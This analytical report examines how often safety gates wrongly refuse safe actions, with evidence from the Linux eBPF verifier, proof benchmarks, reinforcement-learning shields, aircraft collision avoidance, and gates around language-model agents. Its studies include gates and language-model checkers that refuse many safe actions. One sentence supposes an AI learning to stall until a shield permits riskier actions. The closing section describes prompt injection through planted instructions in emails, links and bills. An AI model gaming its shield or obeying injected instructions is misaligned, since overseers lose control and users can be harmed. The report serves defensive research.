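The remaining part of the objection affects recoverable and irreversible actions differently. For recoverable actions, such as adjusting a thermostat or editing an isolated file, the main effect is some risk of wrongly approving an action, because the gatekeeper will approve most of them using a model that could be incomplete. A strict gatekeeper can't rely on recovery to limit what it has to prove about irreversible actions, such as sending an email or publishing a document, so the same uncertainty becomes a reason to refuse them.

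## How many safe actions are refused because no proof can be found?

A gatekeeper can refuse a safe action even if the world model is accurate and the specification covers every effect, because the verifier may fail to find a proof. Most of the evidence of this comes from software. Engineers can often establish that a refused program was safe by studying it line by line afterwards.

### Why some refusals are unavoidable

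Suppose an AI system proposes a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards, looking for one that isn't the sum of two primes. If the program finds one, it shuts down the power grid. The program is safe only if no such number exists. Goldbach conjectured in 1742 that none does, but nobody has proved it. A verifier would have to prove Goldbach's conjecture before it could approve the program.

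Some cases like this will always remain. If a program that does no harm itself is given a final instruction that shuts down the grid, the new program is safe exactly when the original never finishes. A verifier that always judged safety correctly could therefore determine whether any program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that. Rice's theorem (1953) extends Turing's result to every property of what programs do that some programs have and others lack. So a verifier that is sound and always gives an answer must refuse some safe programs.

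The verifier must refuse infinitely many safe programs. If it refused only a finite number, a designer could add those programs to a list of exceptions and obtain the perfect verifier that the theorem rules out. But the refused programs could all be ones that nobody would propose, so this theorem, like the one in *Pandora's Toolbox*, does not determine the rejection rate.

### Proved, refuted or unknown

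A practical verification tool can prove that a property holds, refute it with a counterexample, or stop without doing either, which counts as "unknown". A strict gatekeeper refuses the action unless the tool proves the property.

Time limits cause many of the unknowns. Suppose the verifier has half an hour to check the battery schedule, and it tries every combination of 40 battery groups responding or failing. At a billion combinations a second, checking all 1.1 trillion or so takes 18 minutes. With 41 groups it would take 37 minutes, and the gate would refuse the schedule even if it was safe. A computer twice as fast could handle only one more group in the same time. Good verifiers rule out many combinations at once, but in bad cases their running time can grow just as quickly.

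An operator who logs "unknown" separately from "refuted" at least knows how many refusals a longer deadline or a better prover might reverse.

### The gate in the Linux kernel

The Linux operating system already contains a gate of this kind. Its eBPF technology lets users run small programs inside the kernel, the core of the system, for example to filter network traffic. A faulty program there can crash the whole machine, so a verifier checks each program before the kernel loads it. The verifier follows the possible paths through the program and tracks the range of values each stored number could have. It has to show that the program finishes and never touches memory it shouldn't. It also limits the program's size. *SafeBPF* (2024) gives the limits as 4,096 instructions for ordinary users and a million for privileged ones. The kernel rejects any program that exceeds its limit, even if the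 program is safe.

The ranges are an over-approximation, so the verifier refuses some safe programs. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives an example of one with 800 bytes of memory. The program writes a first record of *u* bytes, then a second record of at most 800 − *u* bytes directly after it. The second record can't go past byte 800, because *u* + (800 − *u*) = 800. But the verifier keeps one range for the second record's starting point, 0 to 800, and another for its length, also 0 to 800. It doesn't track that a later start means a shorter record, so it calculates that the record could end at byte 1,600 and refuses the program.

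The verifier also refuses some safe programs because of errors in code that can never run. *bpf: Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement* (Hao Sun, 2025) gives an example in which a number can only be 0 or −134. The verifier still follows the branch for −136, finds an error there and rejects the program.

Several studies have counted false rejections, but none had a representative sample of the safe programs that developers submit, so their counts don't give a false rejection rate.

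Jia, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex*, searched the histories of popular eBPF projects and found 72 changes that developers had made because the verifier refused a safe program. In 27 cases, they split up or simplified a program that was too complex for the verifier. In 22, they altered the source code so that the compiler would translate it into a form the verifier could analyze. To pass the verifier, the developers of a caching tool called BMC had to split two programs into seven and limit the size of the data the tool could handle.

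A second count comes from *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (Zheng, Ji and colleagues, 2026), which reproduced 235 refusals that developers had reported and classified each by where the repair was made. In 191 cases, the repair changed the program's source code, and the study counts these as bugs. In the other 44, or 19%, the source code was correct, and the repair was made in the compiler, the verifier or the system's setup. The true share of false rejections could be higher, because the developers in Jia's study often rewrote source code that was already safe. It could also be lower, because people are probably more likely to report a refusal that puzzles them than a justified one.

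Results are much better for code already in use. In tests for *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (2026), the standard verifier accepted all 1,820 valid programs in the kernel's test suite and all 2,229 configurations of Cilium, a networking project. But developers had presumably revised much of this code until it passed. The same paper describes five safe programs with unreachable code, all of which the standard verifier refused.

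AI systems can do some of this revising. Zheng, Ji and colleagues gave three language models 75 faulty programs along with the verifier's messages. The best model repaired 28 on the first attempt, and the weakest repaired none. When the researchers replaced the messages with a diagnosis of where the proof failed, the best result rose to 38.

Refusing safe actions can also lead developers to weaken a gatekeeper's protection. *Kernel extension verification is untenable* (2023) argues that kernel developers have been adding built-in functions that let programs get around the verifier's restrictions. The verifier's guarantees don't cover what those functions do, so adding them to avoid false rejections has made false acceptances more likely.

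### Benchmarks for code with proofs

Several recent benchmarks test how often an AI model can write code together with a machine-checkable proof that the code is acceptable. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave models formal specifications and found success rates of 27% in Lean, 44% in Verus and 82% in Dafny, three systems for writing verified programs. The failures can't all be counted as false rejections, because some may be wrong code, which a gate ought to refuse.

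A better measure is how often a model can produce a proof when it is given correct code and a correct specification. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 1,006 programming competition problems. The strongest model tested, GPT-5.5, could write correct code for 97.5% of the problems, but when given correct code, it proved only 13.8% of the programs on the first attempt. A gatekeeper that required a proof on the first attempt would have refused about 86% of these correct programs.

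Within months, a newer model did far better. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) translated a slightly different version of the benchmark into Lean and had Claude Opus 5.5 write the proofs. They also gave the model the original Verus task for the 50 problems with the longest known proofs.

| Model and conditions | Correct programs | Left unproved |
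|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Verus, one attempt | 1,006 | 86% |
| GPT-5.5, Verus, up to ten rounds of repair | 200 | 51.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Verus, one attempt | 50 with the longest proofs | 64% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Verus, up to ten attempts | the same 50 | 2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Lean, tools and up to 40 official checks | 1,007 | 0% |

Much of the improvement comes from letting the model read the verifier's errors and try again. Some could come from memorized Verus proofs, which had been public since May 2026. Memorization can't fully explain the Lean result, because no Lean proofs of these theorems existed before. Serbanuta and colleagues develop the Lean-based verifier they tested, so an independent replication would be useful.

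The problems are easier than a gatekeeper's would be in two ways. They are small, with a median of 33 lines of code, and they all have known proofs, because Xie and colleagues discarded any problem that an AI agent couldn't prove in 20 minutes and that remained unproved after another 20 minutes with an expert's help. The benchmark therefore leaves out some of the programs that a gatekeeper would be most likely to refuse.

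Even a capable prover may not find a proof before the gate's deadline. The median Lean proof took 3.4 minutes, so a gate with that deadline would have missed about half of these proofs. With a deadline of 8.4 minutes, it would have missed about a tenth. The slowest proof took 70 minutes.

Cost can have the same effect as a deadline. The average proof cost $1.35, which is little for a program that will run for years. But an agent that needed a new proof of this size for each of 1,000 actions a day would spend $1,350 a day, and any action worth less than the cost of its proof wouldn't be worth proposing. A cheaper model can help, but only at a high enough effort setting. On ten theorems that had been especially expensive to prove, Claude Haiku 5.5 proved none at its lowest effort setting, stopping within about two minutes on each, and proved all ten at its two highest.

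Using several models also helps find proofs. On DafnyBench, where a model has to restore missing hints in a proof, the best success rate was originally about 68%. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that newer models reached about 89% individually and 96% combined. The combined figure applies to an operator who can run them all, because the gate needs only one valid proof.

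### Letting the proposer supply the proof

A gate doesn't have to search for proofs itself. With proof-carrying code, the proposer submits a program together with a proof certificate, and the gate only checks the certificate. Sun's patches for Linux apply this to the cases the eBPF verifier can't settle:

1. The verifier writes down what would have to be true for the program to break the rule, such as "the program reaches this line and the record ends after byte 800".
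2. A solver outside the kernel looks for a proof that this is impossible. The kernel doesn't have to trust the solver.
3. A small checker inside the kernel goes through the proof step by step. If every step is valid, the verifier carries on with the more precise information.

The proof for the program with the 800-byte memory has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes. Sun's largest proofs are about 8.4 megabytes, and the kernel can check them in about three seconds.

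With these proofs, the kernel accepted 403 of 512 programs it had previously refused, or 79%. This rate is probably a poor forecast for other programs, because Sun produced the set by compiling the same source code with different settings. Alexei Starovoitov, who maintains eBPF, replied that many of the failures were similar, so one improvement could account for many of the newly accepted programs. In *VEP*, Wu, Feng and colleagues require more work from the proposer, because developers must annotate their source code to guide the proof. A lightweight checker then examines the compiled program.

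These results depend on the checker. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in the checker that Sun proposed, including steps that it accepted without checking, and showed that an attacker could forge a certificate for an unsafe program. They wrote a replacement and proved it sound. The safer checker didn't increase refusals in a test on 1,891 certificates. It accepted every certificate that the old checker accepted, and 16 valid ones that the old checker had refused. It also rejected the forgeries.

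Proof-carrying code makes the gate's work predictable, but the proposer can still fail to find a proof. If it then submits nothing, the gate's log will have no record of the lost action.

### ARIA's bet on cheap proofs

In 2025, ARIA cancelled its plan to fund a team that would develop specialised AI systems for this work, because it expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. It put the £18 million into tools instead. In a 2026 thesis, Ammann acknowledges that the effort needed to prove things about a system has scaled poorly with the system's size, but expects this to improve as AI takes over the search for proofs.

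For systems too complicated for an ordinary proof, such as a neural network that controls a grid, the thesis proposes neural certificates. These are learned versions of a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls as a system settles down, like the energy of a pendulum with friction. If an AI system can find such a function for the grid, the verifier can prove that the grid is stable by checking that the function's value always falls, which takes far less computation than finding the function.

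The results on VeriContest support ARIA's bet for small programs. Critics such as Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds would reply that the specification and the world model are harder to get right than the proof, and some evidence supports them even in programming. GPT-5.5 wrote a correct formal specification for only 57% of the VeriContest problems, although competition problems come with unusually precise descriptions. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) reports an audit of 161 problems in Lean. At least one AI agent produced a certified solution for 98% of them, but solutions to only 40% passed the audit end to end. Serbanuta and colleagues say they don't yet know how well their own results will carry over to customers' software, where somebody has to write the specifications from scratch.

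A better prover can lower the rejection rate only as far as the model and the specification allow. In the earlier grid example, a perfect prover would lower the bound from 1 in 5,000 to the actual risk under the model, 1 in 20,000, which is below the threshold of 1 in 10,000, so the schedule would pass. If the risk under the model were 1 in 8,000, the gatekeeper would have to refuse the schedule however good the prover was.

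## How often do safety filters intervene where the dynamics are known?

Control engineers call their gates safety filters, and some of the causes of rejection are easier to isolate in these systems. A few equations can describe how a robot moves, its specification may require only that it not hit a wall, and for small problems a computer can check every possible state. If the filter still rejects safe actions under these conditions, the cause is something other than a vague specification or a missing proof.

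### The least a filter has to block

A maximally permissive, or least restrictive, filter blocks an action only if, in its model, disturbances could then force the system into failure whatever the controller did next. False rejections can therefore arise only if the model or the specification is wrong. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) proves a property of this kind for shields, which are filters for AI agents that learn by trial and error.

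Suppose a fishing boat is on a river above a waterfall. The river is a grid of three rows, each six squares long. The water in the row along the bank is still, the middle row flows at one square per step, and the outer row, where the fish are, flows at two. At each step the boat stays in its row or moves to a neighbouring one, and the current in that row then carries it downstream. The specification is that the boat must not go over the falls. A computer can find the maximally permissive filter in four steps:

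1. Treat all 18 squares as safe.
2. Remove any square from which every move leads over the falls or to a removed square. This removes the last square of the outer row, because the boat can't reach the bank from there in one step and both currents would carry it over.
3. Repeat until nothing more is removed. Here the second pass changes nothing. From the second-last square of the outer row, for example, the boat can move to the middle row, drift to its last square, and then reach the bank.
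4. Block every move that leads over the falls or to a removed square.

The filter allows 33 of the 42 combinations of a square and a move. One of the nine it blocks is moving outwards from the third-last square of the middle row. That move would put the boat on the last square of the outer row, still afloat but with no way to avoid the falls.

### Widening the disturbance bounds

Suppose the designer isn't sure how fast the river flows. The model allows the current in the two moving rows to be up to one or two squares per step faster than expected, though in fact it never is.

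| Extra current the model allows | Removed squares | Allowed moves | Allowed moves into or along the outer row | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 33 | 6 | 0% |
| Up to 1 square per step | 2 | 26 | 2 | 21% |
| Up to 2 squares per step | 3 | 21 | 0 | 36% |

The last column counts every acceptable move equally. As the bound widens, the filter rejects the moves that the boat needs for fishing much faster than the others, because they take it closest to the danger. With the widest bound, the filter still allows nearly two-thirds of the acceptable moves, but the boat can't fish at all. If the current could be arbitrarily fast, the filter would allow only 12 moves, which keep the boat at the bank or return it there from the middle row.

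No study seems to have widened the bounds of a real filter step by step and counted the interventions. The closest evidence is about where a filter's boundary lies. *Safety on the Fly* (2024) tested filters on simulated systems, including a Segway. A filter that guarded against the worst of several sampled disturbances had a more conservative boundary, but it kept the system safe from every tested starting state inside that boundary. A version without this protection classified some unsafe states as safe. Part of the extra caution was therefore necessary, unlike in the boat example, where the wider bounds cause only false rejections.

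A designer who doesn't know a bound on the disturbance has to accept a weaker guarantee. *Inverse Optimal Safety Filters* (2021) describes filters with such a guarantee. A disturbance can push the system out of the safe set, but only by an amount that depends on the disturbance's size.

### Shields that tolerate some risk

A classical shield blocks any action after which a disturbance could lead to failure, even if the chance of that disturbance is one in a million. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that such a shield may block most actions even though it is maximally permissive.

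Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, proposed comparing each action with the safest one available. Their shield allows an action if

δ × (risk of the action) ≤ risk of the safest action

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5, the agent can take up to twice the minimum risk.

The shield was tested on the video game Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. Omitting details irrelevant to safety, such as which dots remain, reduced the model of one maze from about 10^50 states to 10^12. This supports Skalse's argument that a world model can omit most of the world, at least when someone knows which parts are irrelevant.

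During training in the smallest Pac-Man maze, the shield raised the average score from −360 to 535 and the share of games won from 4% to 84%. In a simulated warehouse, a forklift's success rate rose from 16% to 71% when the shield covered the eight crossings nearest the exit. Refusing moves increased the reward because an untrained agent often proposes disastrous ones. In the largest maze, with four ghosts, the shield also raised the score, but the agent won no games with or without it. The shield looked only ten steps ahead, too few to stop the ghosts from surrounding Pac-Man.

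Jansen and colleagues don't report how many actions the shield blocked. They describe letting the shield tolerate more risk whenever the agent stops making progress, which limits how much refusals hold the agent back. This could be dangerous with a more capable AI system, which might learn to stall until the shield allowed riskier actions.

The relative rule has two other weaknesses. If the safest action has no risk, the rule allows only risk-free actions, whatever δ is, so it is as strict as a classical shield. But if every action carries some risk, the agent can exceed any overall limit by taking several allowed risks in a row.

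Heck and colleagues developed shields that keep the total risk below a limit. One of them, the offline shield, starts by allowing only the safest actions. It then adds a choice from a log of the agent's choices if the total risk would stay within the limit even for the riskiest agent the shield would then allow. The researchers tested it in small simulated worlds with a fully known model. The table gives some results for a 20% limit on the probability of failure. The greedy agent ignores safety, and the timid one learned to prefer safe choices.

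| World and agent | Risk without a shield | Actions allowed by the classical shield | Actions allowed by the offline shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, greedy | 12.5% | 2.0% | 96.8% |
| Smaller drone world, greedy | 24.0% | 20.7% | 65.6% |
| Smaller drone world, timid | 1.4% | 55.4% | 85.5% |
| Larger drone world, greedy | 91.2% | 16.0% | 74.3% |
| Larger drone world, timid | 1.6% | 98.7% | 99.0% |

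Three of these agents meet the 20% limit without any shield, so all the refusals they receive are unnecessary. In the corridor, the classical shield blocks 98% of the greedy agent's actions, and the offline shield blocks only about 3%. But in the smaller drone world, the offline shield blocks about one in seven of the timid agent's actions, although that agent's risk is far below the limit. These false rejections were measured with a perfect model and an exact specification.

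How often a shield intervenes depends as much on the agent as on the shield. In the larger drone world, the same classical shield blocks 84% of the greedy agent's actions and about 1% of the timid agent's. The rate of intervention also depends on the risk limit. When Heck and colleagues lowered the limit from 20% to 10% in the corridor, the offline shield went from allowing 97% of the greedy agent's actions to allowing 20%. Without a shield, that agent's risk is 12.5%, which is between the two limits.

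Some of the false rejections are unavoidable. Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can both guarantee a limit on the probability of failure and avoid interfering with every agent that already meets it. Suppose a coin toss sends an agent to one of two rooms, each with a safe door and a door to certain disaster, and the limit is 50%. An agent that takes the dangerous door in only one room meets the limit. But a shield that allowed the dangerous door in both rooms would also allow an agent that always takes it and always fails. The shield therefore has to block the dangerous door in at least one room, which interferes with an agent that takes it only there.

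These refusals occur because the shield observes what the agent does in one room but not what it would have done in the other. A verifier that certified the agent's whole policy in advance could avoid them.

### Collision alerts in airliners

The best statistics on unnecessary interventions come from aviation. Large commercial aircraft worldwide must carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which can instruct the pilots to climb, descend or level off. Its alerts interrupt the pilots' plans much as a refusal would, although it doesn't block any action.

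A study of European airspace by SESAR Joint Undertaking, an air traffic research partnership, assumed that one such alert occurs every 800 flight hours and that half of all alerts are operationally undesired. That is one undesired alert every 1,600 flight hours, or about one in 5.8 million decisions at one decision per second.

This rate is low mainly because there is usually no other aircraft nearby, not because the alerts are selective. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System for Safe, Suitable, and Acceptable Operational Performance* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that more than 80% of recorded TCAS alerts in the United States occurred during normal operations. About half occurred when aircraft were passing each other with a normal vertical separation of 500 feet.

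TCAS projects the aircraft's paths in straight lines and applies many hand-written rules. Its successor, ACAS X, uses a probabilistic model of how aircraft move and pilots respond. Engineers assign penalties to near-collisions and to different kinds of alert, and a computer works out in advance which action has the lowest expected penalty in each situation.

In simulations, Holland and colleagues found that ACAS X reduced the risk of a near-collision from 3.6% to 1.5% of the risk without any system. It also gave 59% fewer alerts, although another passage in the paper puts the reduction at 50%. Alerts that required a disruptive climb or descent fell by 28%. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System X* (2015) later put the reduction in unnecessary disruptive alerts at 25%.

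A better model can thus reduce both kinds of error, but ACAS X also benefits from not having to prove that a collision is impossible. Suppose two aircraft are about to pass 500 feet apart vertically. If the lower one began to climb at 2,500 feet per minute, the gap would shrink to 100 feet in about ten seconds. A filter that had to allow for this climb, and couldn't count on the other pilot to react in time, would give an alert. ACAS X can stay silent because it weights the climb by its probability. This makes it closer to a gate that averages over theories than to one that uses the worst theory.

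The improvement also took Holland and colleagues nine versions and 15 months of tuning. The first version gave fewer alerts than TCAS but reversed its instructions nearly five times as often, and in one simulated encounter changed direction ten times in 21 seconds. The engineers raised the penalty for a reversal and prohibited repeated ones. The final version reversed its instructions about two-thirds less often than TCAS.

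EUROCONTROL's later *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) found similar benefits but also some drawbacks. It used simulated encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours. The airliner version of ACAS X gave about 60% fewer alerts than TCAS, and its safety benefit was 16% to 24% greater when pilots followed the systems' instructions. However, it gave an alert in only 85% of very close encounters, compared with 97% for TCAS. EUROCONTROL found that the encounters without alerts involved aircraft converging very slowly and that the missing alerts did not reduce safety. In one band of altitudes, TCAS was slightly safer when both aircraft carried a collision-avoidance system.

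### Ground-collision avoidance in the F-16

Fighter pilots often fly close to the ground, so a filter that intervenes too early would make many missions impossible. The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, takes control when it predicts a crash. Its designers' first priority was that it do no harm, their second that it not impede the pilot's mission, and their third that it prevent collisions.

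Earlier failures help to explain this order. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, engineers had already put six manual warning systems on the F-16 without changing the accident rate per flight hour. The systems often warned too early, so pilots ignored them or switched them off. The warnings also couldn't help a pilot who had lost consciousness.

Auto GCAS intervenes only after a human pilot would have pulled up, much as a least restrictive filter intervenes only when the system reaches the boundary of the safe set. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) credits Auto GCAS with saving 13 pilots in 12 aircraft since 2014.

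Waiting this long requires accurate predictions, because any uncertainty makes the system intervene earlier, as it did for the car approaching the lorry. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* describes how engineers adjusted the trajectory predictions and altitude buffers after the 2010 tests to protect pilots in more situations and reduce unwarranted activations.

Published figures don't show how often Auto GCAS intervenes unnecessarily in service. One test programme recorded about 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 flight hours, but the testers deliberately provoked them. In Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance flight testing*, an engineer reports no unwarranted activations on the final test flight. Lyons, Ho and colleagues found that test pilots' trust in the system depended partly on whether it avoided such activations.

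### Filters around learned controllers

Filters around neural-network controllers would be a closer comparison for an AI gatekeeper. The US defence research agency DARPA funded work on the safety of such controllers in its Assured Autonomy programme but doesn't seem to have published how often the filters intervened.

Even if such rates were available, they would be hard to compare. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (2022) distinguishes several designs. Suppose a controller makes ten decisions per second and pushes against the boundary of the safe set for ten seconds:

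- A switching filter carries out a safety manoeuvre and then returns control. It may switch back and forth dozens of times.
- A latched filter keeps control until the system meets a set condition, so it may record only one long intervention.
- An optimising filter replaces each command with the closest safe one. It may change all 100 commands, but each by so little that the controller can still do most of its work.

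The value lost to interventions is hard to estimate from their number without also knowing their length and size. The same would apply to a gatekeeper that repairs an AI system's proposals instead of refusing them.

### What aircraft have and general-purpose AI lacks

Aircraft collision avoidance uses a short list of positions and speeds. Holland and colleagues define a near-collision as a separation of less than 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally, so a computer can calculate how close any situation is to failure. Nobody has a comparable measure for an AI system that negotiates a contract or advises a stranger. Without one, a gatekeeper can't calculate the last safe moment to intervene, so it can't wait until then.

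Physics also limits the disturbances. For example, no airliner can climb 1,000 feet in a second. People's reactions to a message and the behaviour of unknown software have no such obvious limits, so a strict gatekeeper could end up like the filter for a river of unlimited speed, which never lets the boat leave the bank.

Aviation engineers can also study their mistakes. Holland and colleagues could test each new version of the system on more than 100,000 recorded encounters. They examined hundreds individually and used the results to remove unnecessary alerts. Designers of a gatekeeper for unusual contracts or experiments will usually have no such records.

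## How often do formal and rule-based gates refuse the actions of language-model agents?

Several studies from 2026 put a gate between a language-model agent and its tools and measured what the agent could still do. The agents rebooked flights, restarted failed jobs, planned household chores and sent messages, nearly always in simulation. None of the gates is a complete formal gatekeeper, because none proves that an action's consequences stay below a limit on harm. Some gates hardly reduced what the agents could do, but one stopped its agent from finishing most of its ordinary tasks.

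### What the gates check

Yu and colleagues used their NOMOS compiler to build a gate that checks each tool call against ten rules for an airline or five for a retailer. Some rules block a call while a condition holds, such as the booking being in basic economy, and others block it until a condition holds, such as the customer confirming the change. The gate takes its facts only from tool results and the customer's own messages, so the agent can't satisfy a rule by claiming that the customer agreed. If a fact is missing, an "until" rule blocks the call and a "while" rule lets it through, so the gate mixes default deny with default permit. It applies its rules exactly but doesn't prove anything about the effects of the calls it permits.

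*Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes VIRF, a system closer to a formal gatekeeper. VIRF checks a language model's plans for a household robot against safety rules and a formal description of the home. A logic program simulates each plan and classifies it as safe, unsafe or unknown. For example, if a plan starts a microwave with a metal pot inside, the program derives a spark hazard. The system then explains the hazard to the language model, which can revise the plan. If a fact is missing, the system asks the user. Its conclusions follow logically from the rules and the description, but they can be wrong if either is wrong.

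Zheng and colleagues compared many gates for actions such as restarting a failed job or changing a database's structure. Some gates use one or two small language models to approve the action. Others run an exact check in the target system or send doubtful cases to a person. The strongest version, a full atomic guard, checks every safety condition within the same database transaction as the action, so nothing can change between the check and the action.

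In *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that rely on remembered facts that may be out of date, such as a customer's address. Their gate, AMV-Guard, estimates the probability that each fact behind an action is wrong, then checks a fact, goes ahead or declines. It goes ahead only if the expected loss and the probability of serious harm are both below set limits. AMV-Guard resembles a gatekeeper that averages over its theories, but its probabilities are statistical estimates, so it classifies actions without proving them safe.

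### Can refusals help an agent finish its tasks?

Yu and colleagues tested a gate on an agent built on a 26-billion-parameter Gemma model in simulated customer service. With the gate, the share of airline conversations that the agent completed successfully and without breaking a rule rose from 32.4% to 47.6%. The gate refused 226 attempts to change the airline's database, and the number of changes that went through fell from 353 to 116. In the retail tasks, the share completed successfully and without breaking a rule rose from 41.0% to 47.8%, while the number of changes fell only slightly, from 611 to 582.

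The retail gain depends on how strictly one reads the confirmation rule. If one "yes" from the customer can cover several announced changes, the ungated agent's safe completion rate was already 47.1%, and the gate adds only 0.7 points, which could easily be chance. The airline gain is still 12 points on that reading.

A high rate of safe completion on the airline tasks is weak evidence that a gate lets useful actions through, because the right response in many of the tasks is apparently to change nothing. When Yu and colleagues repeated the test with a second model, Llama-3.3-70B, the gate let through only 28 changes in 250 conversations, yet task success rose from 22.8% to 46.8%, or 117 conversations. At least 89 of the successful conversations therefore involved no change to the database. A gate that refused every change would have treated those 89 the same way, so its success rate would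 have been at least 35%, well above that of the ungated agent.

Yu and colleagues also cite FORGE, a system that enforces policies written in a logic language. FORGE raised the success rate on airline and retail tasks from 58% to 98%, but its developers had selected only six tasks for this test.

Wu and colleagues tested VIRF on household tasks. The planner alone completed 56.8% of tasks, and 11.9% of its plans included a hazardous action. With VIRF, it completed 77.3% and carried out no hazardous actions. However, the planner alone also lacked VIRF's safety rules. When the researchers added the rules to its instructions, without a gate, it completed 70.5% of tasks, and 0.9% of its plans were hazardous. Most of the gain in completed tasks therefore seems to come from giving the planner the rules, with the gate itself adding about 7 percentage points.

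VIRF's record of no hazardous actions also depends on the planner. With a weaker planner, 1.3% of the plans that passed the gate were hazardous, compared with 11.0% without it.

### How many refusals are mistakes?

The NOMOS gate's refusals looked very precise when compared with hand-written rules, but less so in a second audit. The researchers replayed conversations in which the ungated agent had passed its task, and found 109 calls that the gate would have refused. A more capable language model, given the full policy, judged 57 of them permissible.

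In 48 of those cases, the disagreement was about whether every change needs its own confirmation. In six others, the facts in the record supported the gate. The gate was clearly wrong in the remaining three, and the researchers found a fourth clear mistake among the refusals that the judge had endorsed. So between about 4% and 48% of the 109 refusals were wrong, depending on how one sentence of the policy is read.

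The four clear mistakes had the same cause. The airline's policy forbids changes to basic economy flights but lets customers upgrade their cabin on the same flights. The compiler turned the first rule into a ban on every use of the flight-change tool, which also handles cabin upgrades. The hand-written rules contain the same error, so comparing the compiled rules with them could not reveal it.

VIRF wrongly refused 20.2% of safe tasks. Wu and colleagues call this the false negative rate and use "false positive" for a failure to reject an unsafe task, which can confuse readers who compare papers. Language models also decline tasks on their own, so the gate isn't responsible for all these refusals. The planner alone wrongly refused 16.5% of safe tasks. With the rules in its instructions, it wrongly refused 21.4%, slightly more than with the gate.

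Feedback on rejected plans mattered more. In a version of VIRF that rejected unsafe plans without explaining why, wrong refusals rose to 33.0% and the planner completed only 63.4% of tasks. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to the planner giving up on tasks it could have done safely another way.

AMV-Guard's results show that a high raw rejection rate can be harmless. Wang and colleagues tested it in ToolSandbox, a simulated environment in which agents send messages and change device settings. They gave the agent some outdated memories, and about two-thirds of its proposed actions would have caused harm. The gate stopped all of these and passed every safe action, so its false rejection rate was zero. Its coverage was only 44%, and some of that came from revised actions the agent proposed after a refusal. In another 32% of cases, the agent finished without taking any action that needed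 the gate's approval.

The zero false rejection rate depended on how many checks ahead the gate planned. In an earlier comparison on development data, a version that considered one check at a time passed only 17% of the safe actions, a false rejection rate of 83%. Sometimes no single check could change the decision, although two checks together could. The gate then calculated no benefit from running either one and refused the action. When Wang and colleagues let it plan two checks ahead, it passed all the safe actions. Neither version let a harmful action through.

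The researchers then moved a simplified version of the gate to AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, and adjusted its probabilities to the new data. It refused 29% of the safe actions, and 7.9% of cases still ended in harm, compared with 18.9% without a gate. The agent's task success fell from 35.5% to 28.0%. A policy of checking every fact before acting refused 45% of the safe actions and reduced task success to 11.0%.

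Language models made poor gates in the study by Zheng and colleagues. The most lenient single check wrongly rejected 12% of safe proposals but approved 75% of unsafe ones. The strictest wrongly rejected 63% of safe proposals. Requiring two models to agree reduced unsafe actions but also prevented many useful ones. In tests on a real local database, agents safely finished 79.2% of tasks without a gate and 41% to 49% with the two-model gate, depending on where the models got their information. One of the models rejected almost every proposed change to a database's structure, regardless of the evidence.

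The full atomic guard did much better on the same tasks. It allowed no unsafe effects in 216 trials. Agents finished 81.0% of tasks safely, slightly more than without a gate, so the guard can't have refused many safe actions. It doesn't have to forecast anything, because its safety conditions concern only the current state of the database, such as whether somebody has approved the change. The guard protects less when the database can't check some of these conditions. With a partial guard that couldn't check approvals, agents safely finished the same share of tasks, but unsafe effects occurred in 13.0% of trials.

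### When the useful action looks like the attack

An agent that reads emails, web pages or bills may come across instructions that an attacker has planted in them, which is called prompt injection. The test environment AgentDojo combines ordinary tasks with such attacks in four areas: travel, banking, office work and the messaging app Slack. Yu and colleagues wrote a one-page security policy for each area and compiled each policy into three or four rules. The main rule allows the agent to act only on targets that the user has named, such as a recipient, a link or a hotel. The banking version also allows payments to anyone in the account's transaction history.

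The gate stopped nearly all the attacks, but its effect on ordinary tasks varied widely. When there was no attack, task success fell by 5 points in travel, 8 in banking, 23 in office work and 76 in Slack. Only the losses in office work and Slack were too large to be due to chance.

The Slack agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks fell from 90.5% to 14.3%. A typical task is to summarise an article that a colleague has posted and send the summary to the team. The agent has to open a link that the user never named, which is also what an attacker wants it to do. The rule can't distinguish the two cases, so it blocks both. One banking task has the same problem. The user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the account number appears only in the bill, where an attacker could have put a different one.

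Yu and colleagues measured this trade-off almost directly. In an earlier version of the Slack rules, one rule looked for a piece of information that most of the tools it guarded don't use, so it never blocked calls to those tools. The agent completed 57.1% of its ordinary tasks, and 14.3% of attacks succeeded. After the researchers repaired the rule, no attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 14.3% of its ordinary tasks, a quarter as many as before.

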